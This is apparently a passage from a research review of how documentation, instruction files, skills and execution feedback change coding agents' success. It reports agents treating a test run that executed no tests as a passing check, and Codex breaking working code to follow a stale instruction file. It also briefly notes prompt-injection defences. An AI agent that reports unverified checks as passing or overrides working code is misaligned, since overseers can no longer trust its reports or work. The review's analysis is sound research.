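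### Comments from outside and comments of one's own

Programmers explain their code with comments, which are plain-language notes that don't affect how the program runs. Models also write comments, which then become part of the context for the code they write next. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses these comments to compare information from outside the model with information the model produces itself.

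In one experiment, three strong models wrote solutions to LiveCodeBench problems, each starting with a block of comments. A weaker model was then given those comments as the start of its answer and wrote the rest. When the strong model's solution was correct, its comments raised the weaker model's pass rate by 17.2 points on average. When the solution was wrong, the comments made no reliable difference, though those problems were also harder.

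In a second comparison, which avoids this difficulty, the researchers changed the name of the algorithm or one key step in correct comments but kept the length and tone. Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of these problems without outside comments, 70.8% with the correct ones and 48.2% with the altered ones. The gain evidently came from the comments' information about the solution. The order of the lines mattered less, since shuffling them preserved about two thirds of the gain.

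Comments about a different problem lowered the pass rate by 20.8 points, and random text of the same length lowered it by 17.9. The wrong comments did most of their harm on easy problems, which the models could often have solved without help. This fits the earlier calculation, in which misleading evidence does the most harm where the model was already right.

Correct comments helped all four weaker models. CodeGeeX4-9B, which solved 19.4% of the full set without comments, gained an average of 22.8 points. Gemma-4-E4B, which solved 54.2% without them, gained an average of 12.6 points. The benefit was smaller for the model with more prior knowledge, but still positive.

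Pan and colleagues then tested whether models could get the same benefit from their own comments. They gave 14 models ten prompts about how to comment their code. The prompts changed the amount and style of the comments, but most models showed no significant improvement. The best result recovered about 24% of the gain from outside comments.

Instructions to write comments add no facts about the problem, so they are a form of elicitation. On this evidence, at least three quarters of the gain from outside comments came from content that such instructions could not elicit. The models may still have had some of that knowledge, and a different procedure might have elicited more of it.

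Elicitation can do more when the facts are already in the prompt. In the library study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote working code for 42 of the 97 new functions when it had the documentation. When the prompt also included instructions to reason and to check the code against that documentation, the number rose to 70. The same instructions raised CodeLlama-13B's count only from 69 to 70.

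## Instruction files and skills for coding agents

Documentation and comments usually help with one library or problem. Developers also write standing instructions for coding agents, such as context files and skills, that cover a whole project or class of tasks. An agent therefore receives the same instructions for work it knows well and work it barely knows. If context helps in one case and does harm in the other, these instructions should have both effects.

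### How the text reaches the agent

A context file is usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md and sits in the project's main folder. It contains things like test commands, an outline of the code and the team's conventions. The harness, the software that gives a model tools and runs its code, loads the whole file at the start of every session.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, describe how two products give the model an instruction file. Anthropic's Claude Code inserts the file just before the user's request, with a note that these instructions override any default behaviour. OpenAI's Codex does much the same without the note. The model sees the project's code later, as tool output, when the agent opens a file. AI companies train models to give instructions priority over tool output, so that text planted in a web page or a file cannot redirect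 them. As a result, the model can give more weight to a line in the instruction file than to the code it describes.

Skills load on demand. Zhang and Long explain that the harness first lists only each skill's name and a short description, and the agent reads the full instructions if they seem relevant. In principle this keeps out unnecessary context, because the agent can skip a skill's full instructions when it already knows what to do.

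### Context files and success rates

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested context files on two sets of Python tasks. One was SWE-bench Lite, with 300 issues from 11 popular projects that have no context files. The other was a new set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written context files. The paper's first version called this set AGENTbench, and the latest calls it CTXBench.

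Four agents attempted each task once without a context file and once with a file that the agent's own model had generated from the project. On CTXBench, they also attempted each task with the developers' file. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with an open model.

| Tasks | Context file | Change in success rate (points) | p-value | Change in cost |
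|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | machine-written | −0.5 | 0.87 | +20% |
| CTXBench | machine-written | −2.0 | 0.37 | +23% |
| CTXBench | developer-written | +2.4 | 0.21 | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant, and the gain from developers' files is only about 13 of 552 attempts. But developers' files did significantly better than machine-written ones (p = 0.038), perhaps because a model can only put into its file what it could have found in the project anyway.

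These results are milder than those in the earlier version, from which InfoQ (2026) reported a 3% drop for machine-written files and a 4% gain for developers' files. The earlier abstract concluded that context files generally reduce success and that unnecessary requirements can make tasks harder. The latest version finds no general effect on success and presents the claim about requirements as a hypothesis.

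Agents followed the instructions in the files, which supports that hypothesis. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. GPT-5.2 generated 14–22% more reasoning text with context files than without. Because it adjusts its reasoning to the difficulty of a task, Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the instructions made the tasks harder. But a model told to run more tests has more to reason about even if the bug is no harder to fix. Removing particular categories of instruction from the machine-written files did not change the results.

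Many context files outlined the project, but the outlines did not help agents find the files they needed to change. Agents took at least as many steps to reach such a file with a context file as without one. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly more, partly because it searched for the context file and reread it, although the harness had already loaded it.

The files averaged 641 words, so their length alone probably did little harm. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that Python is so common in training data that models may already have learned the files' information about tools and dependencies. They recommend repeating the experiment in less common languages, which would properly test the hypothesis about prior knowledge.

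Their existing data allow a rough version of that test. Models know the popular projects in SWE-bench far better than the lesser-known ones in CTXBench, so machine-written files should do more harm on SWE-bench. The measured drop was smaller on SWE-bench, but neither drop is distinguishable from zero.

### Run time and cost

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, seem to contradict the finding on cost. They had Codex recreate 124 small changes to 10 projects, with and without the projects' context files. With the files, the median run time fell 28.6%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median amount of generated text fell 16.6%. They did not measure whether the changes were correct, and only checked a sample of 50 for obviously empty or trivial work.

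Both results can hold because they concern different measures and tasks. A run's cost includes the text the model reads as well as the text it writes, and the model rereads the context file at every step. In Lulla and colleagues' data, the median total of text read and written was about 1% higher with the file, even though the runs were shorter. They used tasks that changed at most 100 lines in at most five files, and only projects whose context files covered conventions, structure and purpose. An agent making a small change may save time by learning a project's conventions at the start, but on larger tasks the same file may lead it to do extra testing and reading.

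A smaller experiment suggests that a context file's effect depends on what it contains. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on tasks from three projects. One project's context file includes a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per task without this warning and 2.4 times with it, and the average run time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This comparison covers only five tasks and the difference could be due to chance, but it is plausible that the warning saved time by reducing test runs. In another project, where the tests are fast, Claude Code took 82 seconds longer with the file.

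The context files had no measurable effect on success in this experiment either. Claude Code passed 24 of 45 attempts without the file and 25 with it, and Codex passed 30 of 51 without it and 29 with it. Khatri examined the attempts that came close to passing and found that no context file would have prevented their failures. In one task, for example, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after a failure. The pass rates without the file left plenty of room for improvement, but the agents lacked programming skill rather than facts about the project.

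### Outdated instructions

Context files also go out of date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) took three outdated lines from the context files of active projects: a test command, the location of some code, and a procedure for adding a component. The study had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix bugs in those projects with the outdated line, with a corrected line, and with no line, in 732 runs across 22 tasks.

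Agents used the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs. The command named a folder that no longer existed, so no tests ran. The agents had piped the output through another command to shorten it, which made the shell report success. In 19 of 40 runs, Sonnet's first check of its fix ran no tests.

The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run. Sonnet typically made 7.8 tool calls when the context file had no test command, because it had to work out how to run the tests. The correct command reduced this to 5.8, and the outdated one left it at 7.8. Haiku's runs varied too much to show a difference. No agent corrected the context file, so the next agent would have read the same outdated line.

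Agents followed the outdated procedure to the wrong folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, compared with 16 of 40 when the report named the faulty function. They never used the outdated code location, because none of the tasks required it.

An outdated line about coding style can do more damage, because no error message shows that it is wrong. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the context file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code (running Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature to every project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices.

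Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the instruction file and the existing code in 79 of 80 runs, but usually followed the file. Codex changed working code to follow the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and 17 of those changes broke tests that had passed before. Adding one sentence to the user's own instructions, giving existing code precedence over documentation, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every run then passed its tests. So the agents were able to follow the code, and had deferred to the file because it was an instruction.

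Xu and Wu did not test the projects without a context file, so their results don't show how much the file changes performance. Mohammadi and colleagues made that comparison in an experiment described by Mehtiyev and colleagues. Agents chose the better of two implementations 33% of the time with no written standard, every time when a standard recommended it, and never when the standard recommended the worse one. The agents had only a weak preference of their own, so misleading instructions can do harm even when there is no strong prior to override.

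### Skills written by experts

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured how skills affect performance on 87 tasks in eight domains, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Contributors drew the skills from public collections or their own professional experience and were not allowed to include the answer to a particular task. Eighteen combinations of model and harness attempted each task three times with the skills and three times without.

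The average pass rate rose 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. These gains probably overstate the effect of an average skill, because reviewers had rejected candidate tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference.

The pass rate was lower with the skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four of 54 attempts. Zhang and Long reanalyzed the results and found no significant loss on any task. Li and colleagues compared attempts with and without skills on tasks where scores had fallen. In some cases the skill called for an unnecessarily complicated procedure, replaced a better approach the agent would have taken by default, or recommended a tool the agent could not debug.

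One such task involves grouping data about clouds on Mars. Zhang and Long timed the skill's method and the reference solution's method. The skill's method would take about 24 minutes to compute distances for all the required settings, compared with 23 seconds for the reference method. A skill like this might hurt an agent that already knows a good method. However, Zhang and Long did not check which method the agents had used, and runs with the skill timed out only slightly more often than runs without it.

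Tasks with compact or standard-length skills gained 19.0 and 21.5 points respectively, while tasks with the most comprehensive documentation gained 0.7. Because different tasks had skills of different lengths, the tasks may account for some of the difference.

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before starting the task. The agents' pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, whereas skills written by experts had raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some spent so much effort writing them that they had too little left for the task, and some wrote confident but wrong instructions. Like a model's comments on its own code, self-written skills add no outside information.

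### Skills for software engineering

In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found almost no average benefit from 98 public software engineering skills. They paired each skill with a real project and used a model to write ten tasks that exercised what the skill taught. Each of four combinations of model and harness attempted every task once with the skill and once without, for 3,920 pairs of runs. A solution's score is the share of checks it passes.

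The average score was 76.6% without skills and 76.9% with them. Of the 98 skills, 92 had no statistically significant effect, four helped, and two did harm. With 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about five would look significant by chance, so the smaller effects deserve little confidence. The largest gain and the largest loss are more believable because each appeared in all four combinations.

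The largest gain, 17.7 points, came from a skill about Viper, a library that reads a program's settings. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, compared with only 20 without it. Agents without the skill often wrote their own settings loader, which passed the tests they had written for it but failed the official ones. Since the agents could write a loader, the skill helped mainly by directing them to the library that the tasks expected. The researchers had derived the tasks from the skill, so some of the gain may have come from agents learning what the tests required.

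A skill about Vitest, a testing tool, allows a closer comparison because some agents already did what it taught and others didn't. The projects came without the software needed to run their tests. Without the skill, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini installed this software in four of ten tasks and submitted untested code in the other six. With the skill, it installed the software and ran the tests in all ten, and its score rose by 41.3 points.

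The other three combinations already installed the software in nine or ten of the tasks. Their scores changed by +0.6, +8.0 and −9.5 points, none of them statistically significant. With the same skill and tasks, the benefit nearly disappeared in agents that already installed the software. This is good evidence that the lift from a skill shrinks in such agents, though three results this noisy can't rule out a small loss.

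The largest loss came from a skill about asyncio, Python's standard module for running several operations at once. It lowered agents' scores by 17.0 points, from 83.2% to 66.2%. Models are familiar with asyncio and very familiar with Python, so the loss is consistent with the hypothesis. But Han and colleagues attribute it to broad guidance that fit the tasks poorly, which could also hurt a less knowledgeable agent.

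In another failure, a task asked for four automation files in a folder called `ci/`. Without a skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it copied a closely matching template, including the template's folder, and failed 14 checks because the files were in the wrong place. Haiku could already write the files, but copying the template made it ignore an explicit instruction. The skill's effect was −22.8 points with Haiku, but only −5.1 on average across the four combinations.

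Skills also did not always help when the score without them was low. For 35 of the 92 skills with no significant effect, the score without the skill was below 80%, and for 20 of those 35, adding the skill changed the score by less than two points.

### Does the difference between domains reflect prior knowledge?

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most in domains where models have had less training. Their results by domain are the best-known evidence for this.

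| Domain | Lift | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | +28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | +24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | +18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | +15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | +14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | +12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | +11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
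| Mathematics and operations research | +9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

An early version of *SkillsBench* reported a larger contrast, with a lift of 51.9 points in healthcare and 4.5 in software engineering, but it used different tasks and only seven combinations of model and harness. The latest version has no healthcare domain, and its lift for software engineering is more than twice as large. Figures that vary this much when the tasks and models change are an unreliable basis for ranking domains.

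Every domain improved even in the current table, so it shows no reversal. Lift is smallest in mathematics and software engineering, where models have had a great deal of training, which would fit the claim that lift only shrinks. But the researchers did not measure how much training the models had in each domain, and the pattern disappears if the bare pass rate is used as the measure. Natural science has the second-highest bare pass rate and the largest lift, while finance has the lowest bare pass rate and a below-average lift. Across all eight domains, bare pass rate and lift are almost unrelated.

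The domains also differ in who wrote the skills, how well the skills suit the tasks, and what the tests require. According to Zhang and Long, three tasks, on earthquakes, proteins and floods, have grading rules or definitions that appear only in the skill. Each of these tasks gained nearly 70 points. If all three count as natural science, they account for about half of that domain's gain.

The two benchmarks also give different results for software engineering, with a lift of 11.6 points in *SkillsBench* and 0.3 in *SWE-Skills-Bench*. That gap is larger than the difference in lift between software engineering and five of the other seven domains in the table, so the choice of skills, tasks and scoring can evidently matter as much as the domain.

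Comparing stronger and weaker models avoids the differences between domains, but the results conflict. In *SkillsBench*, the weakest combination gained the least, and all five gains of more than 20 points came from combinations with starting scores between 27% and 36%. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports larger relative gains for smaller models, mostly because they followed the skill's instructions better when given the skill than without it. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), models with higher starting scores gained more when only fully correct work counted (correlations of 0.95 and 0.97), while gains in partial credit were similar for all models. On spreadsheet tasks in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), skills helped GPT-5.4, but some led the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B to attempt complicated procedures that it could not carry out reliably.

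Weaker models may also be worse at using what they read, so a cleaner test uses one model and compares tasks for which it has the necessary knowledge with tasks for which it lacks that knowledge.

*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on eighteen tasks that asked for details of particular scientific studies, such as the exact dose of a reagent, which the models could not have guessed. The models answered in a single attempt, without tools. All four scored 0% without help and 0% with an irrelevant skill in the prompt. With the right skill, they scored between 61% and 78%. The gain must have come from the added information, since an irrelevant skill of the same length had no effect.

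On general programming and data-processing tasks, many of which the models could already solve, adding skills found by a keyword search brought no benefit and slightly lowered the scores of mid-tier models. Sha and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of these skills from that of irrelevant text. The contrast with the scientific tasks fits the predicted reversal, but it could be due entirely to how well the skills matched the tasks, rather than to prior knowledge. The models were given the right skills for the scientific tasks, where they lacked knowledge, but only the search results for the general tasks. When the same search supplied the skills for the 18 scientific tasks, it failed to find the right ones, and the models scored 0%.

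## Feedback from running the code

Developers write context files and skills before an agent starts a task. Feedback comes after the model has written a program and the surrounding software has run it.

In the earlier task of finding the longest run of rising days, the model might write a program that counts the rises instead of the days. Given the temperatures 3, 5, 4, 6 and 7, the program prints 2 when the right answer is 3. The next prompt contains the task, the failed program, and a note with the input, the expected output and the actual output. The model changes the counter to start at one, and the software runs the tests again. The loop ends when the program passes or after a fixed number of rounds.

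Feedback from running the code gives any model new information, because a model can't learn from training on Python what this particular program would print. A strong prior can therefore make a manual redundant, but not this feedback. The expected output can also settle an ambiguity in the task, such as whether the length of a run is counted in days or rises. However, the prompt usually still includes the failed program, which the model may imitate as it would a solved example.

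### Counting the attempts

A feedback loop gives the model extra attempts, which raise the score even if the feedback is worthless. A model that solves a task 20% of the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), so five attempts with feedback must succeed more than 67% of the time to show that the feedback helps. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes work that separates the value of feedback from the effects of resampling, corrected formatting, and extra computation, all of which inflate simple before-and-after comparisons.

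### Feedback in esoteric languages

On EsoLang-Bench, Sharma and Chopra gave models up to five rounds of interpreter feedback, including error messages and the actual and expected outputs. GPT-5.4 had the best result, solving nine of 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98. The table shows how many Befunge-98 problems each model solved.

| Model | One attempt | Eight independent attempts | Up to five rounds of feedback | Feedback with a critic |
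|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Feedback seems to have more than quadrupled GPT-5.4's score compared with a single attempt. GPT-5.4 and the other two stronger models each solved two more problems with feedback than with eight independent attempts, while Qwen and Kimi did better with independent attempts.

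This comparison is rough because the independent attempts used a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more varied and can greatly affect the results. In Shakespeare, the five models solved five problems in total with one low-temperature attempt each, and none with eight high-temperature attempts. Across all five languages, the models solved 46 problems with feedback and 37 with eight independent attempts. Six of the nine extra problems were in Shakespeare.

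In the last column, a second model, the critic, read the failing program and the interpreter's output and wrote advice but no code. Sharma and Chopra report no significant difference from raw feedback (p = 0.803). That p-value is hard to reconcile with their scores, which total 30 solved problems with the critic and 46 without it. Either way, the critic did not help. They suggest that a critic that doesn't know the language adds noise to the interpreter's message.

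### Agents that run their own tests

These low scores no longer show what models can do in esoteric languages. In their June 2026 follow-up study, Sharma and colleagues let agents run any number of programs before submitting an answer. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in one session per language, so it could reuse files from earlier problems. It could submit up to three answers per problem and learned only how many hidden tests each one passed.

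| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

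Extra attempts alone cannot explain the improvement in Whitespace, because every model had scored zero there even with eight independent attempts. The agents could test small pieces of code and keep what worked, whereas the earlier loop only returned the results of complete solutions.

Tools helped some models much more than others. GPT-5.4's average on these four languages rose from 5% with five rounds of feedback to 99.7% with tools, while Kimi K2.5's rose from 0.3% to 11.3%. Both models had started with almost no ability to write these languages, though they could solve nearly all the same problems in Python. A shallow prior therefore leaves room for feedback to help but does not determine how much it helps. Scores on familiar code do not predict the gain either, since all six agents score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified.

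In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code. Generators in other languages also worked. In Brainfuck, Opus solved 64 problems with Python generators, 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, and GPT-5.4 solved 77 to 79 with each language. An agent can test and repair a generator in a language it knows well, then reuse its parts on the next problem.

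Written advice about this method barely helped weaker agents in Brainfuck, but a small library of helper code helped two of the three. The results in Befunge-98 were similar. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved without help, with the advice, and with the advice plus the library.

| Agent | Brainfuck: none | Advice | Library | Befunge-98: none | Advice | Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
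| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently come up with the generators but had trouble building them. Haiku could not use the parts even when it had them.

More feedback did not fix this either. When the researchers varied the number of test runs allowed per problem from three to unlimited, Opus improved in both languages, Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku stayed near zero. Opus also used about half as many output tokens as Sonnet to solve the first 20 Befunge-98 problems, so its advantage did not come from writing more.

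### Feedback in mainstream languages

In familiar languages, models make fewer mistakes that an error message can help them fix. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested six models on 1,651 contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The strongest were GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old. When a program failed, the model received feedback and could revise the program up to twice.

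Feedback raised the average pass rate by 5 percentage points, with gains ranging from 4 points in Python and Java to 6 in Rust. Most of the gain came from programs that had failed to compile. In Rust, the share of programs that failed to compile fell by 8 points, but the share with wrong outputs rose by 3 because some repaired programs had other errors. In a separate test, an example of the input and output made almost no difference.

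The feedback fixed mostly compilation errors, partly because it included more detail about them. If a program did not compile, the model received the compiler's message. If a program gave a wrong answer, the model received only a notice that it had failed the tests, without the input that caused the failure.

In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, feedback may have helped only by giving the model extra attempts. Two rounds of feedback, which allow three attempts in total, added 5 points. The study did not test three independent attempts, but its scores by difficulty level imply that generating five programs instead of one raised the chance of at least one success by about 10 points. Each additional attempt adds less than the one before, so the first two of the four extra attempts would have added at least half of that, or about 5 points.

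The slightly larger gain in Rust fits the claim that gains shrink as the model's prior knowledge grows. But the difference is only 2 points, and it could also be because the Rust programs had more compilation errors to fix.

### Anchoring on a failed program

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the effect of extra attempts from the effect of seeing the failed program and test results. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted 378 short Python problems. After a failure, the model had up to eight more attempts under one of four conditions: it saw the original prompt again, the failed program with a note that it was wrong, the program with its test output, or the program and test output with an instruction to first diagnose the error in words.

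| Model | First attempt | Original prompt again | Failed program | Program and test output | With written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Test output seems to have raised the smallest model's score by 12 points over its first attempt, but the model scored 6 points lower than it did when it started afresh the same number of times.

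The harm came from showing the model the failed program. Models that saw this program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. Verma calls this anchoring. Adding the test output made no significant difference at any model size. A written diagnosis weakened the anchoring somewhat, but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as starting afresh. Adding solved examples from other tasks had no measurable effect, so prompt length probably did not cause the harm.

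Anchoring hurt stronger models less. A DeepSeek model with a first-attempt pass rate of 20% lost 14 points when it was shown its failed programs, while Qwen 7B, which started at 71%, lost 2. Across six setups, the loss was strongly correlated with the first-attempt pass rate (0.96). Verma explains that a stronger model's failed program is usually closer to a correct one, so building on it does less harm.

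This trend is partly arithmetic, because a stronger model has fewer failures to retry. As a share of the tasks each model had failed, the loss was 14–18% in the four weakest setups, 11% for a larger DeepSeek model and 7% for Qwen 7B. The harm still shrinks, but less steeply than in the raw figures. By either measure, the added context hurt the weaker models most, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

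İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found that test results do matter, at least on problems that a model rarely solves. The study tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 model-problem pairs in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Four fresh attempts solved 26 of these pairs, while four attempts with the failed program in the prompt solved only 8. Adding generic debugging remarks to the failed program raised this to 11, and adding facts from the test run raised it to 26, the same as starting afresh.

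In this experiment, the test results only offset the harm of showing the failed program. Even that is uncertain, because the advantage of facts over generic remarks reversed in a small second sample.

Stronger models seem to do better with repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five rounds of repair with five independent attempts on HumanEval. Repair did at least as well for three of the four models, while the smallest, with eight billion parameters, did better with independent attempts. Repair also used 11–54% fewer tokens, whereas in Verma's experiment starting afresh used fewer. This may be because Verma let both methods stop as soon as a program passed, while this comparison let repair stop early but may have counted all five independent attempts every time.

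A small edit is also unlikely to help when the model has misunderstood the task. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which repair did worse than repeated sampling on competitive programming problems. The main difficulty was understanding the problem, and a model that starts over has another chance to read it correctly.

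### Revising a program that already works

None of these loops revise a program that passes, so they cannot show the loss that the hypothesis predicts when a model's own answer is correct. That loss is more likely when a model reviews its work without running tests, because it may wrongly reject a correct program and break it while trying to fix it. İşcan cites Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that such self-correction can lower accuracy on reasoning tasks, and Jin and Chen (2025), who found that models cannot reliably check their own code against a written description.

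Running the code removes much of this risk, because a correct program normally passes the tests and the loop stops. But a wrong test gives misleading feedback, which can do the most harm when a strong model has already written a correct program.

### Searching for better programs

Program search extends the loop over many rounds. The model writes a program, software scores it, and the best program so far goes back into the prompt for the model to change further. Having an earlier program in the prompt did harm in Verma's experiment, but program search selects that program by its score.

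In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) separated the effect of the earlier program from that of the feedback. Two of their tasks are to write Python functions, one that converts durations such as "1h 30m" into seconds and one that converts file sizes into bytes. The starting program handles only a few single-letter units, and the model has to guess the other formats or learn them from feedback. Each run scored up to twelve programs, including the starting one, and kept the best. The table gives the best program's accuracy on separate test cases, averaged over ten runs.

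| What the model saw | Haiku 5.5, duration | Haiku 5.5, size | GPT-4.1 mini, duration | GPT-4.1 mini, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program, no feedback | 95.4% | 65.0% | 63.3% | 73.8% |
| Starting program, four failures | 86.3% | 81.7% | 56.2% | 76.7% |
| Best program so far, four failures | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 92.9% |

The first two rows for Haiku fit the hypothesis. Feedback lowered accuracy by 9 points on the task the model already did well and raised it by 17 on the other. GPT-4.1 mini does not fit the hypothesis. Its accuracy fell by 7 points on duration, where it had started lower, and rose by 3 on size.

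Yang and Shi traced the loss to which failures the model was shown. On the duration task, the first four failures involved only a few formats, and the model wrote code for those but dropped others that it would have included without feedback, such as clock times. Without feedback, GPT-4.1 mini's proposals fully handled 5.8% of the formats that the feedback left out. With feedback on the first four failures, this share fell to 0.3%. Showing four random failures each round instead raised the share to 11.8%, although that increase could be due to chance.

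So accurate feedback can suppress correct prior knowledge if it draws attention to only part of the task. However, the starting prompt did not list the required formats, and a complete task statement would probably have prevented much of this loss.

Building on the best program removed the loss for both models. In the next round, the models saw failures that the new program had not yet fixed, so they saw different formats. Across seven tasks, including five in which the model wrote prompts rather than code, building on the best candidate raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by an average of 24 points. On the two tasks where it already did well without feedback, accuracy changed by −0.2 and +1.0 points, which fits the claim that the gain from feedback shrinks in such cases but does not become a loss.

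Yang and Shi's results probably differ from Verma's because the model saw a different program in each study. Verma's models revised their latest failed program, whether or not it improved on the one before. Yang and Shi's search revised the best program so far and discarded any change that didn't raise the score. Most of Yang and Shi's tasks also had rules that the model could learn only from feedback, and a program carried over from earlier rounds preserved what those rounds had revealed.

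Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, also found that search, in which prompts included an earlier program and its results, outperformed independent attempts. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among several services, with the same number of proposals for each method. On their scale, 0% is a simple baseline and 100% is a reference program that knows the true condition of the radio channels. Independent attempts reached 16.3%, search from scratch 32.1%, and search that began with an existing program 51.0%. These figures do not show how much the earlier program and its results each contributed.

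Over hundreds of rounds, failed trials can crowd the prompt. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve*, call this "context pollution". In searches for an equation that fits a set of data, they saw runs get stuck when they did not find a good solution early. They suspect the summaries of past experiments in the prompt led the model to propose similar ideas instead of a different approach.

Their system limits how many ideas and experiments stay in the prompt, condenses older results into short findings and drops the least promising ideas. If progress stalls, it returns to an earlier point in the search and removes everything since then from the prompt. It records rejected ideas separately, so it can recognise repeats without keeping every failure in the prompt.

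## Separating a real effect from a statistical artefact

In some experiments with documentation and feedback, scores rose on tasks where the model did poorly without help and fell on tasks where it did well. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the pattern can also appear when the added context has no effect, because pass rates can't go below 0% or above 100% and are usually estimated from a handful of runs. Most of the losses on familiar tasks were only a few points, so they could be artefacts.

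### No room to fall, no room to rise

Context cannot lower a model's score on a task the model never solves under the bare prompt, or raise it on a task the model already solves every time. Statisticians call these limits floor and ceiling effects.

Zhang and Long counted such cases in the public run records of *SkillsBench*. They use "cell" for one combination of model and harness attempting one task. Most cells have three runs in each condition.

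| Score without the skill | Cells | Lower with the skill | Same | Higher with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 921 | 0 | 519 | 402 |
| Between 0% and 100% | 400 | 135 | 69 | 196 |
| 100% | 210 | 71 | 139 | 0 |

Skills help only in the top row of the table and hurt only in the bottom row. This doesn't confirm the hypothesis, because scores in the top row could not have fallen and scores in the bottom row could not have risen. In the bottom row, one failure in three runs with the skill counts as a 33-point loss.

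The floor also hides harm, because a skill that made agents slightly worse at everything could not lower any score in the top row, which holds 60% of the cells.

### Lucky runs

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of solving a task, with or without a skill. Three runs without the skill will all succeed 34% of the time (0.7³). The observed pass rate without the skill is then 100%, while the expected rate with it is still 70%, so the skill appears to lower the pass rate by 30 points on average. The table shows every possible result of the three runs without the skill.

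| Successes in three bare runs | How often this happens | Average apparent lift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | +70 |
| 1 | 18.9% | +37 |
| 2 | 44.1% | +3 |
| 3 | 34.3% | −30 |

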